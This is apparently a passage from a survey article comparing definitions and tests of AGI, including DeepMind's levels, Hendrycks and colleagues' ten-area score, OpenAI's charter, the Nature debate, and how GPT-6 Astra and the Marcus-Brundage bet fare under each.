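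*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, DeepMind's 2026 follow-up, lists ten mental faculties, including attention, learning and social cognition, and proposes reporting where a system ranks among people on each. A system below the human median on even one would have a significant weakness. But Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in existing tests of attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking). They did not think the benchmarks available in March 2026 were good enough to produce a reliable profile.

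### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song, Marcus and 30 others, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores an AI out of 10 in each of ten areas of ability taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used account of human intelligence based on a century of test results. A total of 100 means the AI is an AGI.

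| Area | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The areas come from an existing theory, so a developer can't pass by choosing only those in which its system excels. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the definition with this advantage, but notes that the definition doesn't make clear whether success in response to prompts is enough.

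The total is harder to defend than the profile. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights and asks whether a system that retains nothing between sessions can be generally intelligent, however many points it earns elsewhere. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) also proposes an alternative to the simple average. The choice of average matters a great deal. A geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, would give GPT-4 and GPT-5 zero because neither earned any points for storing memories. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend publishing the profile along with the total.

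Another weakness is that the scheme has no human score. A total of 100 requires mastery in every area, so many well-educated adults would presumably fall short. Burnell and colleagues list it among the schemes that lack a robust comparison with people.

Tools can also change the result. Hendrycks and colleagues regard very long inputs and web search as workarounds that hide poor memory. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools. A model that keeps good notes might therefore fail a memory test under the first approach and pass it under the second.

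### Economically valuable work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ..." This definition is based on work rather than mental abilities. Morris and colleagues point out that some abilities have no clear market value, and that legal or social obstacles can keep a capable system from doing work it could do. A system can also be valuable without being intelligent, and Hendrycks and colleagues give the iPhone as an example.

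OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers part of the charter's definition. Its tasks are based on the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience, in 44 occupations across the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. The paper reported that the best models of 2025 were approaching experts in the quality of their work.

Patwardhan and colleagues examined how much time and money models could save with human oversight, but to meet the charter's definition, a system would have to do better than people across most valuable work, with a high degree of autonomy. A job is also more than a set of separate assignments, because somebody has to decide what needs doing and notice when the instructions are wrong.

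### The argument that AGI is already here

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (*Nature*, February 2026), Chen, Belkin and colleagues argue that current language models already have general intelligence. They start from a common definition, the ability to do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do", and accept that any exact threshold would be arbitrary.

Their argument is an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that best accounts for the evidence as a whole. No single conversation or exam proves that someone is intelligent, but the evidence accumulates. Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes the three levels of evidence they consider:

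- **Turing-test level:** basic literacy and adequate conversation
- **Expert level:** gold-medal olympiad performance, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning
- **Superhuman level:** revolutionary scientific breakthroughs

Chen and colleagues say leading models have reached the first two levels. Very few people ever reach the third, so the researchers don't require it for general intelligence. They also don't require a humanlike way of thinking, perfection or mastery of every subject, since no one is good at everything.

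Chen and colleagues devote much of the article to answering objections, several of which Daily Nous quotes along with readers' replies. One objection is that models don't set their own goals. Chen and colleagues reply that an oracle that answered every question correctly would be intelligent even if it never spoke first. Will Conner, a reader, answers that forming new goals in new situations may be part of general intelligence, and that the oracle example rests on the undefended assumption that it isn't.

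Chen and colleagues answer the objection that models have no bodies by arguing that people would consider an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio. Daniel Story points out that this reply conflicts with their definition of AGI. If AGI means doing almost all the cognitive tasks humans do, and some of those tasks involve controlling a body, then requiring an AI to do them isn't biased. Chen and colleagues could avoid this conflict by limiting the definition to tasks that need no body, as Morris and colleagues do.

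They answer complaints about models' false statements, or "hallucinations", by noting that people also have false memories and state them confidently. One reader replies that an expert can usually say which of their answers are uncertain, while a model's errors are hard to predict. Researchers can measure this difference, and it matters more to someone relying on the answers than the number of errors alone.

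The definitions conflict most clearly over learning. Children learn from far fewer examples than language models do. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that standard plays as well as one who took a single year. That is true of skill at chess, but by Chollet's definition the faster learner is more intelligent if both started with the same knowledge. The reply therefore works only for someone who has already rejected that definition.

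*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, also criticizes the article for switching from "general intelligence" to "AGI". Definitions of AGI such as OpenAI's add requirements about autonomy and work, but the switch is easy to miss because the term seems to mean just general intelligence in a machine.

### The reply in Nature

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus accuse Chen and colleagues of changing what AGI means. They say, citing Legg and Hutter, that the term originally meant robust, flexible competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones. The paper is the longer version of a short response in *Nature*.

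The history partly supports Quattrociocchi and colleagues. Goertzel's book required a degree of autonomy, which Chen and colleagues treat as optional. But Quattrociocchi and colleagues also describe economic definitions as a recent departure, although Gubrud's 1997 definition already referred to industrial and military operations.

They then argue that high benchmark scores are poor evidence of general ability, because companies train their models for the tests and performance drops when conditions change. They cite Gu and colleagues' study of medical questions. They also cite economic research, including an estimate that AI will raise total productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. A small economic effect is evidence against AGI as OpenAI defines it. It is weaker evidence against the claim in *Nature*, since businesses may be slow to adopt a capable system.

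The most fundamental objection to inferring general intelligence from a result is that similar behavior can come from different processes. Pigeons can learn to sort photographs by whether they contain people, including photographs they haven't seen before, but few people would conclude that pigeons can reason flexibly. In another example, language models often gave news sources the same reliability ratings as people did, but when the evidence was thin or mixed, the models gave confident verdicts while people tended to withhold judgment.

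This example weakens the case for behavioral tests less than it seems to, because unwarranted confidence is itself a behavior. The researchers found it by giving people and models the same cases under the same conditions. Comparing final ratings was not enough, but a better test was possible. The objection also conflicts with the appeal to Legg and Hutter, whose formula depends only on how much reward an agent earns and "places no limits on the internal workings of the agent." Someone who accepts that definition can object that the tests were too narrow, but can't reject a system because of how it produces its answers.

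### What later results changed

The reply's remarks on mathematics are now its most outdated. Quattrociocchi and colleagues wrote that models had solved only isolated problems, including some from Paul Erdős's list, that such problems may stay open because they are obscure, and that the solutions mostly recombined existing techniques. But the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge and Claude proved in November, was famous. Their proof also combined known ideas, but so does much of the best human mathematics, so recombination no longer shows a clear limit on what models can do. The reply's point about dependence on people holds up better, because Alpöge chose the problem and guided the approach.

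They also said that models struggle with long-horizon reasoning. GPT-6 Astra can now finish unfamiliar games that take hundreds of moves. OpenAI reports that the model completed 72.6% of the computer tasks in the OSWorld 2.0 benchmark, spending about 40 minutes on each. Their claim should be narrower, such as that models are still unreliable on some long tasks. In the forum discussion *On Progress Toward AGI*, gleem quotes Marcus himself as saying that Astra looks like "a genuine advance" and that its use of symbolic models of the world vindicates an approach he has long recommended.

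In their reply, Quattrociocchi and colleagues cited studies first released in 2023 to show that models could do only a small part of most jobs. Those studies were already old when the reply appeared. Patwardhan and colleagues' 2025 results are more relevant, although they cover assignments rather than whole jobs.

Later results have been mixed for Chen and colleagues as well. In March 2026, a month after their article, the best model scored 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that ordinary people could often finish. By Morris and colleagues' rule, this was evidence against the claim that models could do what people typically can. But the failure probably came partly from a harness that discarded the models' reasoning, and one family of games is a small part of "almost all" cognitive tasks. Astra's scores in September removed this counterexample. The Riemann proof, though a joint effort, also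 comes close to Chen and colleagues' superhuman level, which they had said models did not need to reach.

Their evidence from conversation has not become stronger, because GPT-4.5's success in the Turing test depended heavily on its prompt. Their argument now rests almost entirely on expert-level results.

### The claims about GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released Astra in September, its president, Greg Brockman, personally believed the company had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, then said that "AGI has arrived." Both companies stand to gain if customers and investors believe these claims.

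AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man named a definition, test or threshold. The society, which publishes research on AGI, therefore compared Astra's public results with tests that researchers had proposed, from Turing's imitation game to the "coffee test", in which a machine has to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. It concluded that there is no generally accepted test for AGI and that Astra had not been tested on several proposed dimensions.

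OpenAI reports uneven scores, with 97.6% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the benchmark's hardest group of problems, but 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Low scores alone don't refute a claim of human-level intelligence, because many people might do worse.

The society also separates Astra from other OpenAI models. In its comparison, the only evidence listed for Turing's test comes from earlier GPT models. A more capable internal model produced OpenAI's work on the Navier-Stokes equations, which was announced within days of Brockman's and Huang's statements. Astra formalized and checked the proof. Combining the best results of several systems could suggest a general intelligence that no single system has.

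ARC Prize, whose benchmark supplied some of the most striking evidence, did not endorse the claim. It called Astra's results a major milestone and "meaningful progress towards generalization", but repeated its statement from the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most problems in ordinary life.

ARC Prize stated in advance the limit on what success would show, so it isn't raising its standard after the fact, as critics of AI are sometimes accused of doing. Its position also follows from its definition of AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can. Under that definition, failure at games that people learn easily is strong evidence that a system is not AGI, while success shows only that the system no longer lacks one kind of skill.

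### The ten tasks of the Marcus and Brundage bet

Marcus had already set a more demanding test with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had worked at OpenAI. Their December 2024 post, *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, describes a bet on whether AI will be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Both agreed that this would be strong evidence of generality. Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice if AI succeeds, and Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice if it fails. At these odds, Brundage comes out ahead on average only if the chance of success is above 20,000/22,000, or about 91%.

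The terms rule out using ten completely separate systems, though developers may adapt a system to a task at reasonable cost. Judges chosen by both men will decide. According to *2025 in AI predictions*, Marcus expected that no single system would do more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. Marcus referred to the tasks again after Huang's statement.

The judges do not seem to have ruled on any task yet. The table gives the most relevant public evidence as of early December 2026. This evidence falls well short of what most of the tasks require.

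| Task | Closest public evidence |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twists | No direct result for Astra; GPT-5 was weak at remembering visual material |
| Answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text | No direct result for Astra; GPT-5 earned full marks for reading |
| Write engaging obituaries without invented facts | No direct result for Astra; GPT-5 earned no points for avoiding hallucinations |
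| Learn almost any new video game within hours | Strong for the small games in ARC-AGI-3, unknown for most others |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases | No direct result |
| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | No direct result; Astra scored 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has shorter tasks |
| Write Pulitzer-caliber books with little human help | No direct result |
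| Write Oscar-caliber screenplays with little human help | No direct result |
| Make Nobel-caliber discoveries with little human help | The Riemann proof is of that caliber, but an expert guided it |
| Turn written proofs into a form a computer can check | Astra formalized OpenAI's Navier-Stokes proof, but critics found that the Lean version did not match the written one |

For the last task, the bet requires a system to succeed on all 20 papers, which come from different areas of mathematics. A mismatch between the written and formal proofs would make the system fail.

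Success on eight of the ten tasks would be impressive, but failure would be weak evidence that a system is less intelligent than an ordinary person. Marcus and Brundage describe four of the tasks as at the limits of the most proficient humans. A system that did all six of the others would still need two of those four, and hardly anyone could meet that standard. Chen and colleagues' complaint that critics ask more of machines than of people applies well here.

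### Astra under each definition

The answer to whether Astra is an AGI changes with the definition, even though the results stay the same.

| Definition or test | What Astra's public results show | Does this establish AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter's formula | High reward in a few kinds of environment | It can't, because nobody can compute the score and there is no threshold |
| Chollet's and ARC Prize's learning efficiency | With the adapter, fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels | No. The result covers one kind of skill and leaves out experience from training |
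| DeepMind's levels | At least "Competent" performance on those games | No. A level requires comparisons with skilled adults on most cognitive tasks |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' ten areas | Strong mathematics and reasoning, but apparently no published total | No. Long-term memory is among the areas that still need testing |
| OpenAI's charter | 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 and 41.4% on AutomationBench | No. These scores don't show that Astra outperforms people at most valuable work |
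| Chen and colleagues' levels of evidence | More expert-level results, such as 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 | Yes, if their standard is right, but earlier models had already met it |
| Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks | Good evidence on video games and partial evidence on formal proofs | No. The bet requires eight tasks |
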